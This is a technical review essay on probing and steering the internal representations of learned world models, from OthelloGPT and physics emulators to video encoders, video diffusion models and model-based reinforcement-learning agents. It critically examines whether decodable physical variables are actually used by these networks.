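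Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. A small nonlinear probe could read the contents of a square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

To test whether the network used this board, the researchers picked a square and changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded a different disc there. They had to repeat the edit at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise used unedited information about the old board. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves, counting the illegal moves the network included and the legal moves it left out.

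Over 1,000 altered boards, the edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The impossible boards are especially good evidence because the network cannot have memorised the right moves for them.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a much simpler edit works as well. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were right only about 75% of the time. Probes that instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99.6% of the time. The player about to move alternates between black and white, so a linear probe cannot easily convert ownership into colour. Labelling the discs by colour had hidden a linear representation, as a poor choice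 of reference frame can for pose.

They then steered the network by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed one.

These edits show that changing the represented board is enough to change the predicted moves in the right way, but not that every prediction depends on the full board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates the board and then uses it to choose legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often arrived at the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could first read the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once most squares are full. Editing the board still worked in these late positions,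 with 0.11 errors on average, so the network may have more than one way of finding legal moves.

An edit can also change the output as if the variable had changed, but through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Refit the Probe* cites earlier work in which changing a subspace had this effect.

### Editing physical variables

Editing the activations of some large networks changes the physics they predict. Fear, McCabe and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Physics Steering*, studied Walrus, a network trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They took the difference between its activations for contrasting conditions and added it back during a prediction. This could create or remove vortices, strengthen or weaken diffusion, and speed up or slow down the simulation. A direction found in one physical system also worked in others. Similarly, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics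 Live in the Activations?*, reversed the direction of a rolling object in generated video. By contrast, the much smaller fluid networks that Modgil tested barely responded to edits along a direction that a probe could read.

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) set a harder test, in which one edit had to redirect a whole forecast. Their recurrent network has 192 activations and predicts the motion of two colliding discs. They compared its activations on 1,024 pairs of histories that differed in one component of one disc's velocity, and found the directions in which the activations differed most. They then edited the activations once along these directions and let the network run for twelve steps without further input.

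Edits along one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that worked, although the researchers did not try three. So even changing one component of velocity may require an edit in several dimensions. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks trained for the final test. The real edit passed in two of them on forecasts with and without collisions, and in the third it failed only on forecasts without collisions.

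The same approach failed for position because the edits had to be clearly more effective than random or wrongly aimed ones, and they were not. Without those controls, an improved forecast might have looked like evidence that the edit had changed the represented position.

This is strong evidence that the network uses the velocity it represents, but the network did not have to infer velocity, as it would from images. It received noisy measurements of both discs' positions and velocities, and its training data included trajectories with altered velocities.

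A follow-up, *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), tracked what happened to the edit. After one step, only 1% to 14% of its squared size remained in the original four dimensions, but it still steered the forecast. So in a recurrent network, a direction fitted at one time step may miss the same information at the next.

### The pendulum whose energy has no effect

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, argue that a network can represent a physical quantity almost perfectly and make no use of it. Their main example is a small network that receives a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω and predicts its next state. The pendulum's energy,

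E = ½ω² − g cos θ

stays constant as it swings.

They fitted a ridge probe for energy at the layer where it did best, giving a direction u. They then paired each state s with a donor state s′ and swapped the energy reading:

h(s → s′) = h(s) + u(u·h(s′) − u·h(s))

After running the rest of the network for one step, they recorded Δg, the change in one number taken from the output, and compared it with Δφ, the donor's energy minus the original energy. Their main measure is the transfer correlation

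τ = corr(Δg, Δφ)

A value near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and a value near 0 means the two are uncorrelated. As expected, swaps along random directions and along directions fitted to shuffled energies gave values near 0.

For comparison, they froze the network's features and trained a new output head on them to predict the pendulum's turning point, the largest angle it reaches. At that point ω is zero, so E = −g cos θ_max and the turning point determines the energy. They then repeated the swaps with this head in place of the original output.

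They applied the method to several other systems, including Poseidon-B, a pretrained network with 158 million parameters that predicts fluid flows. The last two columns of the table give τ:

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | Next-state prediction | Head trained on a related target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
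| Particle under a central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Two bodies under gravity | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

A probe could read each quantity, but swapping it had almost no measured effect on the next-state prediction. The same kind of swap did affect the heads trained on related targets. Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity, and that probe accuracy does not show whether it does.

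Their main results table also lists an R² of 0.99 for energy in a wave equation, but that figure comes from a network trained on energy. On the network trained to predict the wave's next state, the probe's R² was only 0.13, so the wave equation is not an example of a network leaving a readable quantity unused.

### Testing the argument

A network that already has θ and ω does not need the energy. Over a short time Δt, the next state is approximately

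θ′ = θ + ωΔt

ω′ = ω − gΔt sin θ

and energy appears in neither equation. Liao and Cao accept this point, calling next-state prediction from the full state the worst case for finding that a network uses a conserved quantity. A probe can probably read the energy only because the hidden layer offers many curved functions of θ and ω to combine. When they forced the network to pass everything through two numbers, the R² for energy fell to about 0.003. The pendulum is therefore a good example of a readable variable that a network has no reason to use, but it tells us little about variables that a network must infer. Drag in PokeWorld is one of these, and there the forecasts of a glide did follow it.

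It is also unclear what the network should output after a successful energy swap. Changing one square in Othello gives another board with its own legal moves, but a pendulum's energy cannot change while its angle and velocity stay the same. The edited representation therefore describes an impossible state, with no correct next state to compare with the output.

The transfer correlation could even be zero for a network that did use energy. Suppose a network computed the next velocity from the energy and the direction of swing. Raising the energy would make the predicted velocity more positive for a pendulum swinging right and more negative for one swinging left. If both directions are equally common, these changes cancel. The regression slopes that Liao and Cao report alongside τ cancel in the same way. Measuring the absolute size of each change would avoid this.

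A head trained to output something that depends on energy has to respond to energy, so the new head's value of 0.97 is not very surprising. It is still a useful positive control, because it shows that the swap changes the features enough to affect a head that relies on energy. But training the new head did not change the original network, so the new head's objective cannot have made that network start using energy.

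Liao and Cao answer that the effect of a swap depends on how the quantity relates to the output as well as on the objective. Total momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities that a next-state network predicts, so editing it automatically shifts the output. They report τ = −1.02 for momentum in a system of two bodies joined by a spring. When they trained a network to output a nonlinear function of the momentum instead, τ became 0.60. This comparison has the same weakness as the new head, since it makes momentum the training target. No correlation can be below −1, so −1.02 must be an error or a different measure.

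Swapping one direction can also leave other copies of the energy untouched. For heads trained on the energy-related target, τ fell from 0.70 to 0.19 as the hidden layer grew from 16 units to 64, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. Liao and Cao attribute the fall to redundant copies and therefore treat their positive values as lower bounds. Redundancy could also explain values near zero. Their best evidence that it is a less likely explanation for the pendulum network is that swapping 5 or 16 dimensions also had no more effect on the next-state prediction than a random edit. They did not run this check on Poseidon-B. That network is a U-Net, which passes features from early layers directly to later ones, so information can bypass the layer they edited.

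Liao and Cao claim that a network's use of a quantity predicts how well the network handles new kinds of data. They compared twelve networks on a task that a network could solve with a misleading shortcut. A probe read the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. The value of τ for the related target minus τ for the next-state output had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on data where the shortcut failed.

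Six of the twelve networks relied on the shortcut, with a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14. The other six did not, with a gap of about 0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Any measure that separates two groups this distinct will have a correlation close to 1 with accuracy. The result does show that swaps can detect a difference that the probe missed. Testing whether a larger gap predicts better accuracy more generally would require networks that fall between the two groups.

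## How motion is represented inside large video models

A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, stores each object's velocity as two or three numbers. It uses the same numbers to move the object, detect collisions and calculate the rebound. A network could represent motion as a similarly compact variable that many later computations use. It could also contain many separate traces of motion, each useful for one task. A probe might decode speed equally well in both cases, but editing a single direction in the network's activations would change everything that depends on speed only if the variable were compact and shared.

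Cognitive scientists similarly debate whether people judge physical events with a kind of mental physics engine or with separate rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They conclude that these networks have no compact, shared variables for motion, but some of their inferences are less convincing than their measurements.

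### Prediction error on impossible events

Psychologists study what infants expect by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measuring how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, ran an equivalent test on V-JEPA. Its encoder f turns video into features, and its predictor g fills in the features of missing parts. At each time step they computed the distance

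s(t) = ‖g(f(past frames)) − f(future frames)‖

which they call surprise. The network counts as correct if its surprise is higher for the impossible video of a pair, so guessing gives 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of rendered scenes in which, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. It scored 66% on the GRASP benchmark and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained copies scored close to chance, and VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels instead of features, did only marginally better than an untrained network. These scores use the context length that worked best for each network and property, so they are all best cases.

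The results also varied by property. A smaller V-JEPA detected violations of object permanence on IntPhys with 86% accuracy, compared with 51% for untrained copies. It showed no significant gain over those copies on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos. The amount of video mattered less than its content. Training on 128 hours of distinct tutorial videos was enough for over 70% on every property considered, while training only on short clips of hand actions left the network almost at chance.

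Later work has questioned what an average surprise score measures. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder successor to IntPhys, reports a scene in which V-JEPA's error was no higher when a ball failed to reappear after a long time out of sight. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted the error frame by frame and found similar curves for possible and impossible videos, which makes accuracy based on the average very sensitive to noise. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) adds that an average over a whole scene cannot show whether the error rose at the violation or elsewhere. These objections are strongest for scores near chance and weaker for the 98% on IntPhys, where the two videos in a pair match except for the violation.

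Surprise comes from the network's own predictions, so it is evidence about what the network does, not only about what a probe can decode from it. But it does not show which variables the network represents or in what form.

### A jump a third of the way through

Joseph and colleagues fitted linear probes at every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of the largest VideoMAE-v2 to classify IntPhys videos as possible or impossible. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, then jumped to about 85% to 95% roughly a third of the way through. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The jump occurred at the same relative depth in all three sizes and for violations of permanence, shape and continuity. They call this region the Physics Emergence Zone.

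The study also tested other tasks to check whether any task would produce a jump at this depth. Detecting shuffled videos produced a similar jump, but counting objects, classifying photographs and classifying actions did not. The zone therefore seems to matter for tasks that depend on the order of events across a whole clip.

Smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2, however, did not reliably show this jump. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) probed the small VideoMAE-base on the same videos. Accuracy was 69.8% at the first of its twelve layers and peaked at 70.1%. Because accuracy barely improved after the first layer, it probably rests on simple visual cues.

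A probe could distinguish possible from impossible videos using the activations of the largest version of VideoMAE-v2, although the model's pixel predictions had barely distinguished them in the surprise test. One reason may be that the probe learned from labelled impossible videos, whereas the surprise test involves no such training.

Layers other than the one with the best probe score also support prediction. Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on the features of each V-JEPA 2 layer and repeated the surprise test. The middle layers gave the best results, but even the first layer, where probes fail, did well. The researchers attribute the first layer's result to the new predictor, which can do much of the computation itself.

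### Speed early, direction late

To study motion, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, viewed from above, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Another 280 clips show a ball accelerating from rest. Linear probes on features averaged over the whole clip decoded speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but decoded direction, expressed as a sine and cosine, reliably only from the emergence zone onwards.

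Information about direction emerges late only in a form that applies across the frame. Probes on individual patches of the video showed that early layers already contain signals about direction, but these are tied to particular places in the frame. A probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half only at the zone. In V-JEPA 2 Large, the change came between layers 7 and 8 of 24, after which many patches were each enough to read the direction. Joseph and colleagues compare this to the primate visual system, where early areas detect motion at particular locations and later ones pool it.

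They also argue that the network does not derive acceleration from velocity, because a probe can read both at the same depth. Their clips cannot settle this, because they all have the same length T. A ball that starts from rest with acceleration a has an average speed of aT/2, so a probe that reads average speed can read acceleration too.

A probe could also predict direction partly from position, as it could speed in the face videos. The balls start within a square 4 metres wide and travel up to about 4.4 metres. If the starting points are evenly spread, a ball's final horizontal position alone predicts the cosine of its direction with an R² of about 0.6. Position therefore doesn't fully explain the best probes' R² of 0.97, but it could explain a middling score. On CLEVRER's videos of several colliding objects, scores rose at the same depth but reached an R² of only about 0.35.

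Joseph and colleagues then examined individual neurons, fitting each one's activation y to the ball's direction θ:

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

A neuron's preferred direction, the one that activates it most, is atan2(β₂, β₁). At the emergence zone, the preferred directions covered the full 360° and the fitted coefficients formed a ring. In the first layer the coefficients were disorganised, and speed produced no ring at any layer shown. This suggests that the network represents motion as speed and direction rather than as horizontal and vertical velocities. The data include only eight directions, 45° apart, so they provide little evidence about how the network represents the directions in between.

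### How many dimensions carry direction

A ring needs only two dimensions, but changing the activations within the ring's plane had little effect on the direction that a probe read. Joseph and colleagues therefore used a method much like nullspace projection to count how many dimensions they had to remove before new probes failed. For direction, they had to remove about 40 to 50 dimensions at the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output. For the distinction between possible and impossible videos, they had to remove about 20. They take this as evidence that the variables are not represented compactly.

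The number of dimensions depends heavily on the procedure used to count them. A separate analysis in the same paper lists 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8 and 400 in each of the last four layers. Alam needed only two or three dimensions to remove the possible–impossible distinction from VideoMAE-base, although that is a different network.

Removing a probe's weights is also an inefficient way to erase a variable. Projecting out covariances would take only two dimensions here, one for the sine and one for the cosine. A count of 40 or 50 therefore shows that a linear probe can recover direction in many different ways, not that the network needs dozens of numbers to represent it.

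The steering experiment has a similar limitation. Joseph and colleagues combined the directions found by successive probes into a matrix V with perpendicular columns of length 1, and replaced each representation h with

h′ = h − VVᵀh + Vc

choosing c so that all the probes would read a target angle of 90°. They then fitted a new probe to separate clips and used it to read the edited activations. Before steering, its readings were 82.9° from the target on average. Using one to five of the original probes left an error above 50°, and using 20 reduced it to 11.9°. The main text reports an error below 0.5° when steering along all the probe directions, a figure that probably comes from the same probes that defined the edit.

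The new probe can detect an edit that changes only the old probes' readings. But Joseph and colleagues both edited and read layer 8, so the result doesn't show how the rest of the network responds. If direction can be recovered in many ways, a new probe will probably draw on several of them, and changing its reading will require editing several dimensions. The experiment therefore measures redundancy again and doesn't test whether the network uses the direction it encodes. They studied the encoder without its predictor, so they had no predicted motion to check. A direct test would pass the edited features to the predictor and compare its output with the features of a ball rolling in the new direction.

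The preprint's abstract described an intervention to control direction. The abstract of the conference version, which appeared in July 2026, says more precisely that dozens of dimensions must change together "to change the decoded direction". It also adds that the representations are "brain-like" and hierarchically organised. It still concludes that they are sufficient for physical predictions, although neither the probes nor the steering experiment tests this.

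Alam's steering result is even weaker. Alam added the probe's weight vector to the activations and found that the same probe classified every video as impossible, or every video as possible when the sign was reversed. Adding a large enough multiple of a probe's weight vector must have this effect. Alam also found that edits after layer 5 did not change the reading at layer 5. Information flows forward through the network, so no later edit could have changed that reading, and the result does not support Alam's inference that the relevant representation lies in the early layers.

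### Do different tasks share a variable?

Joseph and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA 2 does not reuse a shared variable across direction, speed and the task of judging whether an event is possible. A model that worked like a physics engine might use the direction of motion to make that judgment. To test for this, they compared the dimensions that their probes used for direction with those used for the possible–impossible task. The average angle between the two sets was 69° to 75° over most of the network's depth, and the angle between speed and the possible–impossible task was 80° to 83°.

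However, large angles are normal in a space of 1,024 dimensions. A random vector typically makes an angle of arccos √(k/1024) with a set of k dimensions. The measured angles for direction follow this formula closely:

| Layer | Dimensions for direction | Measured angle | Angle for a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 79.1° | 80.1° |
| 8 | 136 | 69.1° | 68.6° |
| 10 | 66 | 75.2° | 75.3° |
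| 20 | 400 | 51.6° | 51.3° |

Joseph and colleagues make the same comparison for a related measure of overlap, and treat the match with chance as evidence that nothing is shared. But two probes can be perpendicular and still decode the same variable if each uses a different copy of it. This is a realistic possibility because their own count suggests that motion direction is encoded with high redundancy. The probes also had fewer training videos than input activations, so many different weight vectors would have fitted equally well.

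A network could use direction to detect impossible events without encoding both in the same dimensions. A later layer could read the direction, use it to detect an impossible turn, and write the result to different dimensions. Even a physics engine would store an object's velocity and a warning about an impossible event as separate numbers. A more informative test would be to erase direction from the network and check whether the network still distinguishes impossible videos.

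Their attention experiment provides better evidence. In attention, a transformer updates each patch with a weighted sum of information from other patches. Joseph and colleagues noticed that some attention heads at the emergence zone concentrate on patches nearby in space and time. They set the weights on nearby patches to zero in the zone, rescaled the rest and fitted or tested probes for several tasks. One time step in the table covers two frames:

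| Attention removed | Direction, R² | Direction from single patches, R² | IntPhys (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.72 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 0.30 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 0.41 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | below 0 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| Within 13 patches and 6 time steps | below 0 | below 0 | 50.8 | 11.2 |

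Moderate suppression impaired performance on both motion tasks but hardly affected photograph classification. Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and the possible–impossible distinction depend on the same local attention, even though they occupy different dimensions.

In the same table, removing attention within three time steps reduced the IntPhys score almost to chance, while direction remained readable at 0.83. Removing attention within three patches and one time step made direction almost unreadable but left the IntPhys score at 61.7%. A readable direction is therefore not enough for the possible–impossible judgement, and some of that judgement survives without it. This is more direct evidence than the angles for their view that the tasks differ. The table does not include results for removing an equal amount of attention at random or in other layers, so it is less clear that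 the local heads in this zone are special.

### Codes shared across objects

A network might also represent a variable the same way across objects, such as a push to the left whether a red cube or a blue one moves. Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested this in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects* (2024), using much smaller networks and five sets of videos, from simple blocks to rendered 3D objects.

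Their main network encodes frame t as a vector z(t), and a second part d predicts the next vector from z(t) and an action a(t), where there is one. The loss is

‖z(t+1) − d(z(t), a(t))‖² + max(0, λ − ‖z⁻ − d(z(t), a(t))‖²)

where z⁻ is the representation of an unrelated frame. The first term rewards accurate prediction, and the second pushes the prediction away from unrelated frames until the squared distance reaches λ. For comparison, they trained a network with separate slots for different objects, and one that learned to match altered copies of a single frame and so received no information about time.

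They then took pairs of frames in which only one object changed, and trained a linear classifier to identify that object from the absolute change in each activation. With the most training data, the predictive network scored close to 100% on the two simplest datasets and around 70% on the harder ones. Untrained networks scored slightly above chance, and the network trained on single frames scored close to chance. Autoencoders trained to predict the next frame also generally separated objects better than those trained to reproduce the current one. Unlike in Modgil's fluid test, training on single frames could not replace training on change over time.

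The objects were separable even though they shared neurons. Suppose one object changes activation 1 a little and activation 2 a lot, while another does the reverse. A linear classifier can tell them apart although each object changes both activations. Saanum and colleagues also found that the same action, such as moving or rotating, produced similar changes whichever object it affected. They suggest that this lets the network apply what it has learned about one object to another. The predictive network often predicted the objects' behaviour at least as well as the slotted network did.

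When the same action was applied to different objects, the resulting changes in activations were less similar in the slotted network than in the predictive network, but the slotted design almost guarantees this. Two objects in different slots involve different activations, so the similarity is close to zero even if each slot represents the action identically. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that slots prevent sharing. The similarity within the predictive network still shows that a representation need not be either one compact variable or a set of unrelated traces, since the network's codes for objects overlap and yet have a common structure.

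### Comparing training objectives

It remains unclear which training objective makes physical information easiest to decode. In *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared the V-JEPA family, which predicts features; the VideoMAE family, which fills in pixels; and LTX-Video, a diffusion model that generates video by removing noise.

They used two benchmarks. A scene in IntPhys 2 has two possible and two impossible clips, and a probe passes only if it rates both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random ratings would pass one scene in six, or 17%. Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) has pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, and a probe must get both right, which independent guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The table gives the percentage passed at each network's best layer, first with a linear probe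 on averaged features and then with an attentive probe, a small transformer that processes the features patch by patch:

| Network | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 51.0 | 56.9 | 48.7 | 94.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 47.3 | 93.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 35.3 | 66.7 | 43.9 | 93.7 |
| VideoMAE | 35.3 | 58.8 | 37.5 | 92.0 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 38.6 | 91.1 |
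| LTX-Video | 49.0 | 47.1 | 50.0 | 84.3 |

Punzo and colleagues conclude from the attentive probes that the V-JEPA family makes physical information most accessible. With linear probes, though, LTX-Video comes first on MVP and second on IntPhys 2. The IntPhys 2 test set has only 51 scenes, and V-JEPA 2.1 leads VideoMAE by four of them. Punzo and colleagues suspect that unstable probe training caused VideoMAE-v2's score of 15.7%, which is about what random ratings would give.

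Shuffling the frames tested whether the scores depend on motion. On MVP, it cut the MLP probes' scores by 39% to 61%. On IntPhys 2, it had no effect on V-JEPA's attentive probe or V-JEPA 2.1's linear probe, so those scores may depend on appearance. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ in size and training data as well as in objective. Their main comparison does not include untrained networks.

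*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports the opposite ranking. Esmati, Nath and colleagues used linear probes on IntPhys and InfLevel, and found an average accuracy of 81.3% for the diffusion model WAN-1.3B and 71.4% for V-JEPA 2 Large. But these figures average over all the layers of each network. If a third of V-JEPA 2's layers were at chance and the rest at 85%, the average would be 73%. WAN's best layer reached 88.9%, which is within the range that Joseph and colleagues found for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys. So the average depends more on how early the information becomes readable than on how well each network represents it.

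### Motion inside video diffusion models

Diffusion models let researchers check an edit against a generated video. Kneifl and colleagues probed three large diffusion models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They rendered 200 clips each of rolling, colliding and thrown objects, added noise to the compressed video and recorded the networks' activations during a single denoising step. Ridge probes decoded speed, direction, momentum and gravity from these activations, often far better than from the noisy input.

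The information was concentrated around the object. Probes worked better when the activations were averaged over the 1% to 2% of positions on and around it than over the whole frame. A probe on the activations at a single time step could read gravity with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81. One step of the compressed video gave only 0.07 to 0.12, even without noise, so the networks must combine information from several time steps and make the result available at the object's location.

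A probe could also partly read an object's speed after a collision from time steps before the collision. These networks process all the frames of a clip together, so this is not necessarily a forecast.

The same probe often worked in new scenes. Kneifl and colleagues changed the background, viewpoint, object shape or number of objects, and used ten clips to adjust only the probe's scale and offset. The median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but 0.30 for Open-Sora. Probes that averaged over the whole frame still worked after a change of shape but failed after the other changes. In Wan and CogVideoX, at least, the activations near an object can be read in much the same way across scenes, which whole-frame probes alone would not have shown.

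They then edited the activations while the networks generated videos of a rolling ball. When a ball would have rolled left, pushing the activations towards the probe's "right" direction made it roll right more often than a text prompt did, in all three networks. Pushing towards "left" never made it roll right. Unlike the steering of V-JEPA 2, these edits changed the networks' output. The controls did not include random edits of the same size, though, and the leftward push is a weak substitute because the balls were already rolling left.

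The edit added a fixed pattern of vectors, with a different vector at each position in the video. Adding the same vector at every position did not work. Whether direction counts as one-dimensional therefore depends partly on whether the researcher treats the activations at all positions as one large vector or averages them first.

As with language models, the layers where a probe works best are not necessarily the ones that affect the output most. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of WAN at a time and used a probe to score how implausible the resulting video was. Noise in layers 3 to 5 of 30 had the largest effects, while plausibility was best decoded from layer 22. Noise in an early layer passes through every later one, so some of this difference would arise in any deep network.

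Probes of diffusion models also need a demanding baseline, because a network that removes noise well makes visible motion easier to decode. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), which studies models that generate human movement, examines what the activations add to the network's current estimate of the clean result. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot separate good denoising from a representation of physics when the clean video already contains the variable. Gravity is a better test in this respect because it was hard to decode even from the clean input. Their probes decode the values of physical variables but do not test whether those values obey the right laws.

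## A readable state without the right dynamics

A probe on a network's encoder tests what the network represents about the present. If a mug turns 6° per frame but the network's predictions advance it by only 5°, a forecast twelve frames ahead will be 12° short. The probe score can still be perfect, because every new video frame shows the encoder the correct angle and the probe never reads the forecast.

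Planning with a world model depends on the model's forecasts. Maes and colleagues cite probe results as evidence that LeWorldModel's representation has "meaningful physical structure", but its planner chooses actions by applying the predictor repeatedly to its own output. A planner like this can fail if the predictions are inaccurate, even when every variable it needs can be decoded from the representation.

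### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider state their two conditions for a faithful world model in terms of its encoder and its learned dynamics. Let s(t) be the true state of the world, a(t) the action and z(t) the representation that the encoder computes from everything observed so far. Let f̂ be the learned dynamics, which take a representation and an action and predict the next representation. Once the encoder has received enough frames to infer quantities such as speed, the conditions are:

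- **Correct dynamics.** f̂(z(t), a(t)) = z(t+1). The prediction matches the encoding of the real next step.
- **State sufficiency.** If two representations are equal, the true states are equal too.

A network that gave every frame the same vector would trivially meet the condition on dynamics, so the definition also requires state sufficiency. Neither condition requires the state to be linearly readable, so a reversibly scrambled state can still be faithful.

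To measure the dynamics, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider encode the start of an episode and apply f̂ repeatedly with the recorded actions but no further observations. They compare the result after H steps, ẑ(H), with the representation of what really happened:

LRC(H) = R²(z(H), ẑ(H))

Latent rollout consistency is measured by computing R² across episodes for each activation and weighting the activations by their variance. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. State sufficiency is tested with nonlinear probes, although good decoding cannot prove that each state has its own representation.

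Every network has its own representation space, so the scores might not be comparable across networks. As a check, they also decoded physical states from the predicted representations and compared these with the true states. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 across networks and tasks.

### Noise in a perfect simulator

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider first demonstrate the problem without a learned network. In their version of CartPole, a controller has to swing a pole upright and balance it by moving a cart. The planner uses the true simulator to try 50 random action sequences, then takes the first action of the best one. They damaged this perfect model in three ways:

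- They used the true state as the representation and added noise to the transitions. Probes kept an R² of 1 at every noise level, while rollout consistency and reward fell.
- They added the same noise after scrambling the state with a reversible nonlinear function. Nonlinear probes still had an R² of 1, but linear probes did poorly even with no noise at all.
- They left the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder. Probe scores stayed high and reward could stay high too, but rollout consistency collapsed.

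The R² of 1 for the unscrambled state is true by construction, because the representation is the state. The result therefore proves that a readable state can exist without the right dynamics, but it doesn't show that this happens in trained networks. The new measure also has a limit, because low rollout consistency does not by itself mean that a network has learned the wrong dynamics. With the noisy encoder, the transition rule is exactly right, but small errors in the starting state grow during the rollout.

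### Three world models on simple tasks

The learned models in the study differ in their training signals. DreamerV3 reconstructs its observations and predicts reward, TD-MPC2 uses reward but not reconstruction, and LeWorldModel uses neither. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained versions of each on true states and on images for CartPole, Pendulum (swinging up a pole with a motor) and Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm to a target). They tested the models' rollouts on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

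Positions were easy to decode, with errors between 0 and 7% of a shuffled-label control's error in most conditions. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22% and were much larger for networks trained on images. Rollouts from images also deteriorated faster, and on CartPole they visibly diverged from the true motion within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time.

Networks trained on short prediction horizons have little reason to represent velocity accurately, so missing velocity might explain the poor rollouts. To test this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new image-based networks on CartPole that also received the true velocities while encoding observations. During the rollout itself, the networks had to carry the velocities forward on their own. Each cell of the table gives rollout consistency after ten steps, then the velocity error, both in percent:

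| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 / 2.3 | 97.4 / 1.2 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| Image sequence | 63.8 / 9.5 | 29.6 / 11.5 | 96.7 / 10.2 |
| Image sequence and velocity | 37.9 / 8.1 | 80.8 / 1.9 | 99.6 / 1.3 |
| One image | – | 27.7 / 130.6 | 79.4 / 130.4 |
| One image and velocity | – | 79.5 / 1.8 | 99.3 / 1.3 |

Supplying velocity greatly improved TD-MPC2's rollouts and slightly improved LeWorldModel's, which were already accurate at this horizon. DreamerV3's rollouts got worse, but its velocity error barely fell, so the extra input hardly reached its representation. Its result is therefore weak evidence about whether missing velocity had limited its rollouts.

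LeWorldModel with a single image shows why both conditions are necessary. No probe could read velocity from it, yet its rollout consistency was 79.4%, higher than DreamerV3's with a sequence of images. The cart and pole probably move too little in ten steps for the missing velocity to matter much.

Even with accurate short rollouts, LeWorldModel was not a good controller. It earned a reward of 757 from true states, but 151 from images and 178 from images with velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30-step rollouts they measured.

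Missing information cannot be the only problem. In another experiment, the true CartPole state went through up to three layers of reversible nonlinear mixing before it reached the encoder. The mixing preserved all the information, but LeWorldModel solved the task only with no mixing or one layer. With two layers it failed, even though its position error was still only slightly above 1.5%.

### Reward and rollout accuracy

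Conversely, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 often earned high rewards with image inputs despite poor rollouts. TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead and relies on a learned estimate of the reward after that, so errors at step 30 need not affect its decisions.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this explanation by removing TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy components and planning with its frozen dynamics alone. With a long enough planning horizon, the versions trained on true states still scored about 900 out of roughly 1,000 on Pendulum and CartPole. The versions trained on images scored only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. Both did well on Reacher, where looking one step ahead is enough. The components trained on reward had evidently been compensating for inaccurate dynamics.

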